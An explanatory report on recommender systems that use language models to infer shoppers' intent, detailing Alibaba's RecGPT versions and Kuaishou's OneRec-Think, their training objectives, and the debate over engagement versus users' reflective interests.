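# Recommender systems that infer user intent before recommending

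## What it means for a recommender to infer intent

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to look through. Online shops use recommenders to fill their home pages, and video apps use them to choose the next clip. Most rely on patterns in behaviour, such as which items the same people tend to click on. Since 2025, some large companies, including the Chinese shopping group Alibaba and the short-video company Kuaishou, have added language models that generate a hypothesis about what a user is trying to get or do before the system chooses items. Such a hypothesis, in words or in internal vectors, is an *inferred intent*.

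Researchers disagree about whether inferring intent makes recommendations better for the people who receive them, partly because the word "intent" covers at least three different things. An imaginary shopper, Lena, helps distinguish them. Lena is training for her first marathon. She also often opens a shopping app around midnight and scrolls through the flash sales, where a countdown clock runs beside each discount.

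### From a billion items to one screen

A large platform cannot examine every item closely each time somebody opens the app, so it narrows the catalogue in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a report by ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, gives typical sizes. *Retrieval* picks thousands of candidates from about a billion items. *Ranking* then scores them in two passes. The first leaves hundreds, and the second uses more computation to put those in order. All this takes a few hundred milliseconds. According to *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, many platforms also *rerank* the list for aims such as diversity, fairness and monetization. If Lena's ten best-scoring items are all headphones, reranking is the stage that mixes in other products. Retrieval matters more than the little computation it uses would suggest, because the later stages cannot show her a pair of running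 shoes that it missed.

Ranking needs a quantity to rank by, and platforms mostly use predictions of *engagement*: measured behaviour such as clicks, page views, viewing time and return visits. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, reproduces a simplified scoring formula for a social media feed:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

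P is a predicted probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a share counts as much as a certain like. The negative terms show that the platform does not rank on engagement alone, but every positive term is a forecast of something the user will do.

The forecasts come from logs. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, set out the standard recipe. Each training example contains a user *u*, an item *i* and a label *y*, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The model turns the user and the item into vectors (lists of numbers) and computes from them a matching score *f(u,i)*. A function σ squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the vectors to make this quantity small:

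loss = −[ *y* log σ(*f(u,i)*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*f(u,i)*)) ]

When Lena taps a half-price blender at 12:20 a.m., *y* is 1, and the loss falls if the model raises the blender's score for her. After enough such taps by her and others, the vectors encode that shoppers with histories like hers open discounted kitchen goods. If the model also receives the time of day as an input, it can learn that they do so late at night. The procedure doesn't require a reason for this behavior. In the *RecGPT Technical Report*, a 2025 account of its own system, Alibaba criticizes recommenders of this kind for learning "clicks from clicks" and so reinforcing what similar users have already consumed.

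### What a language model adds

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Hou and colleagues say its advantages for recommendation include broad knowledge of the world, an ability to interpret ordinary language, and some capacity to reason. Suppose Lena bought energy gels in March and blister plasters in April, and has just searched for a running belt. A click model links these products only if enough other shoppers produced similar combinations. A language model can also link them because they appear together in many texts about marathon training, and it can predict the usual next step, such as replacing worn shoes some weeks before the race.

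The model can make such connections in a *chain of thought*, which is readable text it generates as intermediate reasoning before its answer. For Lena, the model might list the gels and plasters, suggest that she is preparing for a race, and conclude that she needs shoes.

*Latent reasoning* does the intermediate work in learned tokens or vectors, which people can't read directly, instead of in written text. Efficiency is a large part of the motive. *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) notes that written reasoning takes a lot of computation to generate and may contain redundant or weakly grounded material. ByteDance's retrieval model does something similar to latent reasoning. Before it generates a candidate item, it predicts a few "decision" tokens for things such as whether the user will buy, at what value, and how new the product category is to her. Staff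 can shift those predictions towards a business objective by changing a setting, without retraining the model.

A language model produces tokens, so a recommender built on one must represent each item, such as a blender, as tokens. A *semantic ID* is a short code of discrete tokens that stands for an item and that a language model can read and generate. *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds these codes by successive approximation. A text encoder turns the item's title and category into a vector. The procedure finds the nearest entry in a first codebook (a fixed list of reference vectors), records that entry's number, subtracts the entry from the vector, and repeats the process on the remainder with a second codebook, then a third. The three recorded numbers give a code of three tokens. At first the codes are arbitrary symbols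 to the language model, so engineers train it to translate between codes and product titles and to predict the next code in a shopper's history.

Two kinds of training then teach the model to reason before it recommends. In *supervised fine-tuning*, engineers continue training the model on inputs paired with the outputs they want. Here the input is a user's history, and the output is a passage of reasoning followed by the item the user chose next. According to *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a second language model typically writes the passage after being shown the chosen item. The passage therefore explains a known answer rather than recording how anyone arrived at it.

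*Reinforcement learning* works without a model answer to copy. The recommender makes several attempts at the same case, a formula gives each attempt a number, the *reward*, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The main part of the reward that He and colleagues use is

1 / 2^(*L* − *m*)

where *L* is the length of the item's code and *m* is the number of opening tokens that match the item the user went on to choose. With a three-token code, a full match earns 1, two correct opening tokens earn ½, and a complete miss earns ⅛. The reasoning earns nothing on its own account. A false story about Lena that ends in the right blender scores as well as a true one.

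### Three senses of intent

*A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) reviews 85 papers and finds that researchers rarely specify what they mean by intent. Some treat it as roughly the same as observed interest in a product category, while others use it to mean the user's reason for opening the app.

In the narrowest sense, Lena's intent is her next action, which at twenty past midnight is probably another tap on a flash sale. This definition is very useful in practice because the platform finds out almost at once whether its prediction was right. The loss and the reward above are also based on it.

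In a richer sense, Lena's intent is the motive behind what she has already done. Jannach and Zanker point out that a plain "customers also bought" list takes no account of motive, since its design doesn't distinguish a shopper who wants an alternative from one who wants an accessory. After Lena buys shoes, whether the shop should show her more shoes or socks depends on why she was shopping. Yet the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou's recommendation team, states that a user's intent is "never directly observable". The report calls recommendation reasoning *abductive*, meaning that it goes from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain the evidence, and more than one hypothesis may fit. Lena may have bought the gels and plasters because she is training for a marathon, or because her husband is. She may visit at midnight to wind down after an evening run, look for a present,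 or put off sleep. A system could predict her next tap quite well whichever of these explanations is true, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that it has inferred her motive correctly.

The third sense is what Lena would, on reflection, want the system to serve. This report calls these her *reflective interests*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap between behaviour and reflective interests with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, while hoping that someone will take it away. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. They argue that a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy will make the same mistake if it infers what they want from their behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*,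 give online examples, such as people replying to a post because it angers them or watching addictive videos out of temptation.

Brown borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, and second-order desires, what we want to want. Lena wants to look at the flash sales but may wish that she didn't. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, express the same idea in terms of choice, defining a person's considered preferences as the choices she would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control.

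Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass*, a study of a tool for adjusting video feeds, that asking people what they want is not enough, because they often have no settled answer. They distinguish stated preferences, which a person gives when asked, from reflective ones, which emerge as she keeps thinking about her goals and how she wants a feed to use her time. People don't always reject their impulses on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some content is more like salad than chips, and Lena might decide, after some thought, that ten minutes of bargains at midnight is harmless fun, or that she would like to get her shoes in good time and have fewer reasons to be awake at one.

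A correct guess about motive doesn't settle this question. If Lena opens the app to put off sleep, she would quite possibly rather nobody served that motive. A shop that knows about the marathon could help her by reminding her about shoes a month before the race, or it could take advantage of her by timing a countdown offer on energy gels for the hour when she finds offers hardest to resist.

### Two designs

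Engineers have put language models into recommenders in two main ways. In one, the language model writes a user profile for a separate retrieval system. Alibaba's RecGPT, which runs on the home page of the shopping app Taobao, turns a shopper's history into a written profile and then into *item tags*, short phrases describing products the shopper may want. The retrieval system then matches these tags to real products. Lena's profile might mention race preparation, and one of her tags might be "cushioned road running shoes". The later stages are unchanged, so they still rank the shoes against the blender for a place on the screen.

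In the other design a single model reasons and then generates the item. Kuaishou's OneRec-Think and OneReason work like this, and so does the academic system of He and colleagues, who write the process in two steps:

τ ~ π( · | *C* ), then *y* ~ π( · | *C*, τ )

Here π is the model, *C* is the user's history together with an instruction, τ is the reasoning text and *y* is the semantic ID of the recommended item. The bar means "given". In the second step the model has both the reasoning and the full history, so it can pick Lena's next item directly from her past behaviour, regardless of the reasoning text. Li and colleagues add that such models usually learn to recommend before they learn to reason, so a good recommendation that follows some reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning helped. This is less of a concern with the profile design, at least for products that enter through a tag,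 though RecGPT's retrieval also uses behavioural signals.

A single generative model that replaces the whole cascade of stages can still depend on the old ranking objective. According to *OneTrans-V2*, a ranking model supplies the reward during training in OneRec, the family that includes Kuaishou's reasoning models.

### The dispute

One view is that inferring intent brings recommendations closer to what users want on reflection. A system that works out that Lena is preparing for a race can recommend what she needs for it, while a click model would keep showing her flash sales. Lazar and colleagues argue that recommenders built on language models could infer people's goals in natural language and select content that matches their reflective preferences.

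Others expect inferred intent to strengthen *engagement optimization*, which means training or tuning a system to raise engagement measures. If the system is still rewarded for clicks, a better model of Lena will make it better at getting her to click, including at midnight. Lazar and colleagues share this worry and write that language-model recommenders will probably inherit the same incentives if only the incumbent platforms develop them.

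A third position is that the written reasoning does little to improve recommendations. Kuaishou's team reports that two earlier models, OneRec-Think and OpenOneRec, did not perform significantly better with a chain of thought before the recommendation (*thinking mode*) than without one (*non-thinking mode*), although the team says that OneReason later did. Li and colleagues found that, during conventional training, nearly as many individual reasoning sentences lowered the probability of the correct item as raised it.

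The worry about engagement and the doubt about written reasoning can both be partly true of the same system. A model trained on clicks may hold in its vectors a precise estimate of when Lena gives in to a discount. It may also write a sentence about supporting her marathon goals, but recommend the blender with or without that sentence.

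## How RecGPT turns a shopping history into recommendations

RecGPT chooses products for "Guess What You Like", the recommendation feed on Taobao's home page. Alibaba described V1 in the *RecGPT Technical Report* (July 2025), V2 in the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (December 2025), and V3 in the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (July 2026). V3 appears to be the latest. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (August 2026) belongs to a separate line that began with RecGPT-Mobile, which uses language models on the user's device to infer intent.

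All three keep the basic sequence of interests, item tags and retrieval, but carry out the steps differently.

### V1: which behaviour counts

The average Taobao user has more than 37,000 records of past behaviour. V1's language models can process 128,000 tokens at a time, which leaves fewer than four tokens per record, too few even for a typical product title.

Alibaba begins by keeping only what it calls reliable behaviours. These are purchases, favourites, additions to the cart, searches, and clicks that involve some attention, such as opening a product's details or reading its reviews. It drops ordinary product clicks because it considers them very noisy and a weaker reflection of interests.

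This filter keeps Lena's search for a running belt and her purchases of energy gels and blister plasters. It removes her 12:20 a.m. tap on a half-price blender, which she closed again. The filter removes inattentive behaviour, but people are often attentive when they act on impulse. If she had bought the blender, the purchase would have counted as a strong sign of interest, however little thought she gave it.

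It is also unclear how strictly Alibaba excludes clicks, because the full interest prompt in the report's appendix has a place for a click sequence beside the purchases and searches. Alibaba may include only the attentive clicks there, but it doesn't specify.

The system next compresses the history. A language model shortens each product's description to its name, category, brand and a few other attributes. The system then groups the records by type of action and date, using days for the past month, months for the rest of the past year, and years for anything older. Finally, it regroups them by product, so that a recurring set of products appears only once, after all its dates and actions. One line of Lena's history might read "March (search, purchase), April (purchase) | energy gels, blister plasters". This format raises the share of histories that fit into the model's input from 88% to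 98%.

### The interest prompt and its training

The first language model receives the compressed history, Lena's age, gender and location, and a list of preset interests that might apply to her. Alibaba asks the model to act as a shopping guide, reason step by step, and list more than ten interests.

Much of the prompt is about what to leave out. The model must separate long-term interests from short-term situations, check whether a behaviour continues over time, and discard it if it doesn't. It must not rely on a single action or a short burst of purchases. It also compares purchases with the shopper's age and gender to exclude probable gifts.

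These rules would stop the model from inferring that Lena is a parent because she spent a week shopping for a friend's baby. They work less well for her marathon. Running is a long-term interest, but the race is temporary, and it determines what she needs and by when. A model that follows the prompt might well record "running" and leave out the marathon. V1 also refreshes each user's interests only once every two weeks, so it suits hobbies better than short-term needs.

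Alibaba counts an inferred interest as correct only if it meets two criteria. The first is *willingness*, meaning that the interest is voluntary. Buying cleaning products doesn't qualify, and neither does learning a skill because a job requires it. The second is *reasonableness*, meaning that the behaviour strongly supports the inference. Buying a tennis racket supports an interest in tennis. Buying yoga pants doesn't establish an interest in yoga, since the buyer may just like the clothes, and buying merchandise from the anime *The Prince of Tennis* suggests an interest in anime rather than tennis.

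The willingness test comes closer to measuring reflective interests than clicks do. Alibaba describes a genuine interest as one that fits a person's values, experiences or aspirations. But reviewers apply the test to a shopping record without consulting the shopper. The test also excludes some things that people want on reflection. For example, a smoke alarm counts as a necessity rather than an interest, though most people would probably be glad of a reminder to replace an old one.

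Alibaba trains the interest model in three stages:

1. The model practises 16 preparatory subtasks with about 16,300 examples, arranged from easy to hard. Early subtasks include matching a search query to a product category. Later ones include inferring from waterproof headphones that somebody likes outdoor sports. A single subtask, working out what to buy from a query such as "0–1 year old baby clothes", supplies 13,300 of the examples, and no other has more than 300.
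2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generates 90,000 examples of interest profiles. Human reviewers cut these to 19,000, and the smaller model learns to imitate them.
3. The model generates examples of its own. Human reviewers and a second language model, which Alibaba has trained on the reviewers' earlier verdicts, select 21,100 of them for further training.

The headphones example is hard to reconcile with the standard for a correct interest. If yoga pants are weak evidence of an interest in yoga, waterproof headphones are weak evidence of an interest in outdoor sports. The first stage rewards the kind of speculative inference that reviewers are supposed to reject in the later stages.

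The automated judge is imperfect too. It agreed with human experts on interests 77% of the time, up from 68% before its training, and on item tags, which are easier to check, 93% of the time. Human evaluators who tested the finished system accepted 74% of the interests from the model that Alibaba deployed, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 60% for Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model without the special training. V1 predicts 16.1 interests for the average user. If the 74% holds across users, about four of those interests fail Alibaba's standard.

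### From interests to tags

In its second step, V1 predicts item tags. The tag model receives Lena's interests and her sequences of purchases, searches and clicks. It must produce at least 50 tags, each with a core word and some modifiers, such as "outdoor waterproof non-slip hiking boots". Each tag comes with the associated interest and a rationale. For Lena, one entry might be "cushioned long-distance running shoes", linked to running, with her gels and plasters as the reason.

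The tags should suit the season, avoid vague words like "smart", and leave out anything the user has clicked, bought or searched for in the past month. The last rule reduces repetition, but it also excludes running belts, which Lena searched for last week and is probably still looking for because she hasn't bought one.

Training for the tag model starts as it did for the interest model, with filtered examples from DeepSeek-R1 and then from the tag model's own output. A tag passes the filter if it matches the stated interest, draws on the user's data, is specific, and describes a product that exists. For example, the tag "calcium powder for the elderly" fails if the user is 20 and has no relevant history.

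After that, Alibaba updates the tag model every two weeks using clicks and purchases from the previous 14 days. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, first removes records that don't fit the user's interests or the season. The title of each remaining product then becomes the tag, and QwQ-32B infers an interest and a rationale that would explain the user's behaviour. Finally, the system keeps at most 80 products per user and two per category so that popular categories don't dominate.

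In the second of these steps, QwQ-32B can infer a motive from a click. Suppose Lena's profile includes cooking, and she tapped the blender. QwQ-32B may keep the record because it fits her profile, and write that she likes making smoothies. The tag model then learns to suggest blenders to shoppers like her and give that reason. The rationale explains an answer that was already known, as Li and colleagues pointed out about training passages.

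Alibaba measures the tag model by its *hit rate*, HR@30:

HR@30 = (1 / number of users) × Σ 1[*c*ᵤ is in *P*ᵤ]

Here *c*ᵤ is the category of the next product that user *u* interacts with, and *P*ᵤ is the set of categories covered by 30 predicted tags. The bracket equals 1 if the category is in the set and 0 otherwise. Updates every two weeks raised the hit rate from 36.7% to 37.8%. The hit rate measures whether the tags cover the right category, which may contain a great many products, but not whether they capture the user's motive.

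### Retrieval by user, item and tag

A tag is only a phrase, so V1 still has to find products that match it. It uses three neural networks, which Alibaba calls towers. The user tower turns Lena's ID and behaviour into a vector *h*ᵤ. The item tower turns a product's category, brand, price, sales and other features into *h*ᵥ, and the tag tower turns the words of a tag into *h*ₜ. Multiplying these vectors gives two scores:

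collaborative score = *h*ᵤ · *h*ᵥ

semantic score = *h*ₜ · *h*ᵥ

The first measures how well the product fits Lena's past behaviour, and the second how well it fits the tag. For the first score, training minimizes this loss:

*L*(col) = −Σ log [ exp(*h*ᵤ · *h*ᵥ) / ( exp(*h*ᵤ · *h*ᵥ) + Σ exp(*h*ᵤ · *h*ᵥ′) ) ]

In each term, *v* is a product the user clicked, and each *v*′ is a sampled product she didn't click. The loss falls when the clicked product's score rises relative to the scores of the others.

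The semantic score relies on clicks as well. Its main loss, *L*(tag), has the same form, and its positive examples pair a clicked product with that product's tag. A further loss, *L*(cate), pulls the tag towards other products in the same category and pushes it away from those in different ones. The total is

*L* = *L*(col) + ½ *L*(tag) + ½ *L*(cate)

When Lena opens the app, the retrieval system combines the scores:

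final score = β × collaborative score + (1 − β) × semantic score

For example, suppose a pair of marathon shoes has a collaborative score of 1 and a semantic score of 3, while the blender has scores of 3 and 0. If β is 0.5, the shoes win by 2 to 1.5, but if β is 0.8, the blender wins by 2.4 to 1.4. Alibaba doesn't publish the value it uses, so outsiders can't tell how much the inferred intent counts in V1's retrieval.

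The retrieved products go on to the existing ranking stages, and another language model writes short explanations to show beside them. Alibaba's description of V1 as an alternative to learning "clicks from clicks" applies mainly to the interest profile. From the tags onwards, clicks are part of the input and the training data, and the retrieval towers learn from them directly.

### V2: a planner, experts and an arbiter

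After launching V1, Alibaba added several parallel routes, each with its own language model and extra information, such as the weather or trending events. Every route processed the user's whole history, which averaged 32,000 tokens. The routes also duplicated one another's recommendations at a rate of 13.46%. V2 therefore analyses the history once and divides the remaining work.

It begins with a stronger form of compression. V1 shortened product descriptions but kept them as text. V2 replaces each product title or search query with a single vector. An embedding model turns the text into a vector *h*, and a small network called an adaptor converts *h* into a form that the language model can take as input:

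*z* = *W*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The language model stays fixed. Alibaba records how the model answers a prompt with the full text, then trains the adaptor until the compressed prompt leads to the same answers. Some of the training questions test whether the compressed prompt keeps details, such as which season a pair of slippers suits. In Alibaba's example, a history of 21,349 tokens shrinks to 5,158. On average, the 32,000 tokens become 11,000.

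A language model called the *Global Planner* then receives the compressed history, a profile of the user's attributes and interests, and current conditions such as the weather, the season and trending events. It uses these to write several *personas*, each representing one side of what the user may want. For Lena, it might create a running-equipment expert, a home-cooking expert and a fashion expert.

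Each persona goes to an *expert*, a language model that writes tags for that persona only. In Alibaba's notation,

*T*ₖ = *f*(*p*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the persona and *T*ₖ is the resulting set of tags. Since the expert doesn't receive the full history again, the persona has to contain everything that matters. If the planner mentions Lena's running but not her race, the running expert has no way to recover the date.

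Another model, the *Decision Arbiter*, pools the experts' tags and selects a final set. It uses the user's history, profile and current conditions, and it evaluates the tags together, which helps it avoid near-duplicates. It can reject a poor tag from the running expert, but it can't add a tag that no expert wrote.

Alibaba illustrates the process with a 35-year-old woman in Tianjin. The weather is turning cool, and the Mid-Autumn Festival and Halloween are approaching. The planner creates experts in women's fashion, children's products and health. The fashion expert suggests a wool-blend cardigan. The children's expert suggests a moisturizing lotion for the dry season and a Halloween costume. The health expert suggests adjustable dumbbells, based on the woman's earlier interest in fitness. The cardigan, lotion and dumbbells reach the final selection.

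This is probably V2's clearest advance over a click model. The system can suggest a costume even if none of the woman's recent clicks involve Halloween, because the language model has learned what people do in late October. It is less clear that the suggestion reflects her own intent. A parent may make costumes at home or ignore Halloween, and the date alone can't be used to identify which parents will buy one.

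RecGPT trains the experts on users' later behaviour. For each training case, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, selects the categories in a user's later behaviour that fit the persona. If Lena goes on to look at running socks, a blender and cat food, only the socks become a target for the running expert. Every case needs exactly 15 targets. When too few categories fit, GPT-4 generates plausible ones, and when too many fit, the system samples from them. The experts therefore learn to imitate a mixture of real behaviour and categories that GPT-4 generated. Reinforcement learning then rewards tags that cover the categories of users' later interactions, provided the tags also meet minimum standards for quality and diversity.

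In the first, supervised stage of this training, weather-related cases make up 1.19% of the data and trending topics 6.97%. Ordinary behaviour patterns account for 32.17%, and general language tasks, which preserve the model's broader abilities, make up slightly more than half.

V2 also changes how products get from the tags to the screen. The user tower now produces several vectors for each user instead of one, so that Lena's running and her cooking don't blur into an average. A separate rule then determines which of the products from the language-model channel receive exposure. Alibaba derives it from an optimization problem and, in the live system, simplifies it to a threshold. Product *i* gets exposure if

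*s*ᵢ + α(*o*ᵢ − ō) + *r* > λ

Here *s*ᵢ is the platform's predicted revenue from clicks on the product, *o*ᵢ is the predicted revenue from sales, and ō is the average of *o* across the candidates. The weight α sets how much sales matter. The term *r* rises when too few products from this channel pass and falls when too many do, and λ is the threshold.

The rule allows some exploration, since *r* can promote products that would otherwise be left out, but even then it selects by expected revenue. If the platform expects Lena neither to click on nor to buy the shoes that best fit her race, a more profitable product will replace them.

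### V3: memory in place of rereading

V2's planner still processed the whole history at every pass, about 55,000 tokens for very active users. The planner accounted for roughly 95% of the computation in the intent analysis. Much of this work was repetitive, because a user's favourite brands and repurchasing habits hardly change from one pass to the next.

V3 saves the results in a persistent memory. A language model goes through the full history once and condenses it into *memory units*. Each unit has a short summary of the user's preferences and a label, such as "K-pop Fandom", usually from a fixed list of several hundred behaviour patterns. It also stores favourite brands, the periods when the user was active, its creation date, and index numbers that point back to representative records. Alibaba puts the reduction in tokens at 94.5% in one part of the report and 80% in another.

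Every two months, the system updates the memory as follows:

1. It takes the existing units and the behaviour recorded since the last update. It doesn't return to the full history.
2. For each unit, the model looks for new behaviour that belongs to the same pattern. If it finds some, it rewrites the summary to describe the user's current state. If it finds none, it leaves the unit as it was.
3. It examines the new behaviour that fits no existing unit. Where this forms a coherent pattern, the model creates a new unit.

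In Alibaba's example, a parent's "Infant Care" unit moves from products for 0–6 months to those for 6–12 months. After the parent buys pet food, a new "Pet Parenting" unit appears. The "Outdoor Running" unit, with shoes, GPS watches and marathon supplements, stays the same because the parent has done nothing new in that area.

That last case could cause trouble for Lena if she runs her marathon in October and then gives up running. She would produce no running-related behaviour, so the procedure would leave her unit unchanged. Alibaba describes steps for updating, retaining and creating units, but none for deleting them. The stored activity dates may help the planner discount an old interest. A mistake in an early summary could also persist, because later updates build on the summary without rereading all the records behind it.

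Between updates, the planner works from the memory and the user's recent behaviour. This reduces its computation to 44.2% of V2's, including the computation needed to maintain the memory.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google that also uses language models to build personas. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* groups this work with systems that reason over a user's entire history at once, without reusing earlier analysis. By that account, the main difference is that RecGPT-V3 reuses its earlier conclusions about a user. This reduces the computation it needs but gives old conclusions more influence over new ones.

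### Adding semantic IDs to tags

Item tags lose information. Alibaba notes that even a tag like "lightweight running shoes for marathon training" matches a large and varied set of products. V3's experts therefore produce semantic IDs as well as tags. The tags describe what the user wants, and the semantic IDs point to particular regions of the catalogue.

To build the codes, Alibaba combines each product's text, image and attributes into one vector. It trains these vectors so that products that often occur together in behaviour logs and have similar content end up close together. It then uses two rounds of the successive approximation described earlier to turn each vector into a two-token code. Each round uses a codebook of 32,768 entries, which allows just over a billion combinations. Because the logs help shape the vectors, the codes contain information about shopping behaviour that a product's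 title lacks.

The language model builds on Qwen3-14B and has to learn 65,536 new tokens. It first trains on sentences that pair a code with a product's title and category, then on translation and next-click exercises like those described earlier. General text makes up about 10% of the data in the first phase and 20% in the second.

Alibaba also trained a version without the general text. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, was 4.7%, compared with 92.7% for the standard version. Its category hit rate was 22.5%, compared with 30.5%. Broad knowledge may help the model understand shoppers, but this version also lost most of its ability to follow instructions, so some of the drop could come from badly formed answers.

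Tags and codes seem to contribute different things. The average tag covers 1.40 product categories, while the codes that accompany it cover 0.84. The categories covered by two randomly chosen users' tags overlap by 11.4%, and those covered by their codes overlap by 4.6%, so the codes are more specific to the person. Combining tags and codes improves retrieval only slightly. In an offline test, the hit rate for individual products among the top 500 results was 15.03% with tags alone, 15.39% with codes alone, and 15.71% with both.

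### Ten tokens in place of 2,700

The other major change in V3 is that it replaces the experts' written chain of thought with at most ten latent tokens. The written reasoning took about 2,700 tokens per case, far more than the tags that followed it.

The process starts with an ordinary written chain of thought. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives the input *x*, writes a reasoning text, and then gives the tags *y*. V3's model first learns to imitate this. Alibaba then substitutes a short sequence of latent tokens, *z*, for the text. In terms of probability,

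*p*(*z*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

It splits the reasoning text into blocks of up to 20 lines and assigns one latent token to each block. For a text of *N* lines, the number of tokens is

*K* = min(⌈*N*/20⌉, 10)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A text of 130 lines becomes seven tokens. If the text has more than 200 lines, the ten tokens cover only the first 200.

A new token has no meaning at first, since its vector consists of random numbers. In a warm-up phase, Alibaba replaces random stretches of the reasoning with latent tokens and trains the model to predict the text that remains. This moves the new vectors into the range that the model uses for ordinary words. Next come reconstruction exercises, in which the model sees a latent token and has to write out the block it replaced. The exercises start with one hidden block, continue with several, and end with the whole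 text. The loss is

*L* = −log *p*(hidden text | *x*, latent tokens, any visible reasoning, *y*)

so the model does better when the tokens help it to recover what is missing. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that depends on how highly the platform's click-prediction model scores the products that the tags retrieve.

In a test with 1,000 cases, the average output fell from 2,840 tokens to 122, and the total time fell from 1,020 seconds to 295. Alibaba reports nearly the same category hit rate as with written reasoning.

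Alibaba also says that the system can turn the latent tokens back into a readable rationale on demand. A fluent rationale is weak evidence of what the tokens contain, because the loss also gives the model the input *x* and the finished tags *y* when it reconstructs the reasoning, and it could write a plausible rationale from those two alone. In one published example, the rationale begins by repeating that the user owns a compact luxury car and likes cute cartoon decorations, both of which were already in the input.

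The input *x* also limits what the expert can infer. It contains the user's recent clicks, with a semantic ID and a short title for each product, and a persona in which the planner has already interpreted the user's circumstances. In another published example, the persona describes a woman who needs bags for commuting and short trips and likes practical designs with some decoration. The expert then picks out the bags among her recent clicks and recommends similar styles. The reconstructed text describes the task as finding products "the user is most likely to click next".

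Any inference that Lena is preparing for a race therefore has to come mainly from the planner. The running expert would use her recent clicks to choose among shoes and socks. The clicks that V1 treated as too noisy for inferring interests are one of the two inputs to V3's reasoning. The persona helps filter them, so a running expert would presumably skip the blender, while a home-cooking expert would pick it up.

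The tags and semantic IDs finally go to a new retrieval model. Alibaba points out that training on clicks alone would favour popular products over those that match the inferred intent. It therefore trains the model to prefer products in this order:

clicked and relevant > not clicked but relevant > not clicked and irrelevant

The training loss is the sum of a click loss, weighted 1, and a relevance loss, weighted 0.5. For a tag about marathon shoes, a pair that Lena clicked should rank first, then a pair she ignored, then a blender she ignored. This order doesn't cover a blender she clicked. That blender can outrank the shoes she ignored, because the click loss raises the score of every clicked product and Alibaba doesn't use clicked products as negative examples against unclicked ones in the relevance loss.

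## How generative recommenders reason before choosing an item

Kuaishou's reasoning models take a history of semantic IDs as input, generate a chain of thought, and then generate the next item's ID. RecGPT instead relies on a separate system to find products that match its tags.

OneRec, Kuaishou's earlier generative recommender, could not take the middle step. It learned only from sequences of item codes, so it could generate only codes. Suppose Lena's energy gels have the code 212-4071-88 and her blister plasters 212-3950-6. After enough similar histories, OneRec could learn that the code for a certain pair of running shoes tends to come next. But it had no tokens for words like "race" or "because", so it couldn't explain why, even by generating more codes.

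A language model has the opposite problem: it can write about marathons, but it first has to learn what the codes stand for.

### OneRec-Think

*OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Kuaishou's first attempt to combine reasoning with generative recommendation. The system adds 24,576 tokens to the vocabulary of a language model with eight billion parameters, 8,192 for each of the three positions in an item's code.

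The first stage of training aligns these tokens with text. At first, training changes only the vectors of the new tokens. It uses user profiles that mix words and codes, combining a person's attributes, searches and summarized interests with the items they used. The whole model then learns to continue these profiles, predict the next item in a history, and describe an item from its code. It also trains on ordinary text to keep its general language ability.

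The second stage teaches the model to write rationales. Real histories are long and noisy, and Liu and colleagues report that an aligned model often fails to reason usefully about them. They therefore begin with an easier task. They take the item a user chose next, pick out the past items most relevant to it, and ask the model why somebody with those past items would choose this one. The answer becomes training text for the harder task, in which the model receives the full history and must produce both the rationale and the item. The loss is

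*L* = −[ Σ log P(*r*ᵢ | *H*, *r*₍<ᵢ₎) + Σ log P(*s*ⱼ | *H*, τ, *s*₍<ⱼ₎) ]

Here *H* is the prompt with the user's history, the *r*ᵢ are the tokens of the rationale τ, and the *s*ⱼ are the tokens of the item's code. The subscript < means all earlier tokens in the same sequence. Every token has equal weight, so if a rationale has 200 tokens and the code has three, nearly all the terms concern the wording of the rationale.

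Choosing past items by their relevance to the answer also limits which rationales the model can produce. If Lena bought the blender, the selection would probably include her other kitchen purchases, and the model would attribute the blender to an interest in cooking. Her other midnight bargains might suggest a different explanation, but the selection would leave out most of them because they have little to do with blenders.

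The third stage is reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same case, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This is common in recommendation, where the catalogue is so large that all the attempts may miss the item the user chose and score zero.

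Liu and colleagues get round this by giving partial credit. After each chain of thought, the model generates the *K* item codes it considers most probable, and the best of them determines the reward:

reward = max over the *K* codes of Σ 1[ŝₗ = *s*ₗ]

The sum counts the positions where a generated code matches the code of the item the user chose next. If Lena bought shoes with the code 305-17-940 and the closest of the *K* codes is 305-17-22, the reward is 2.

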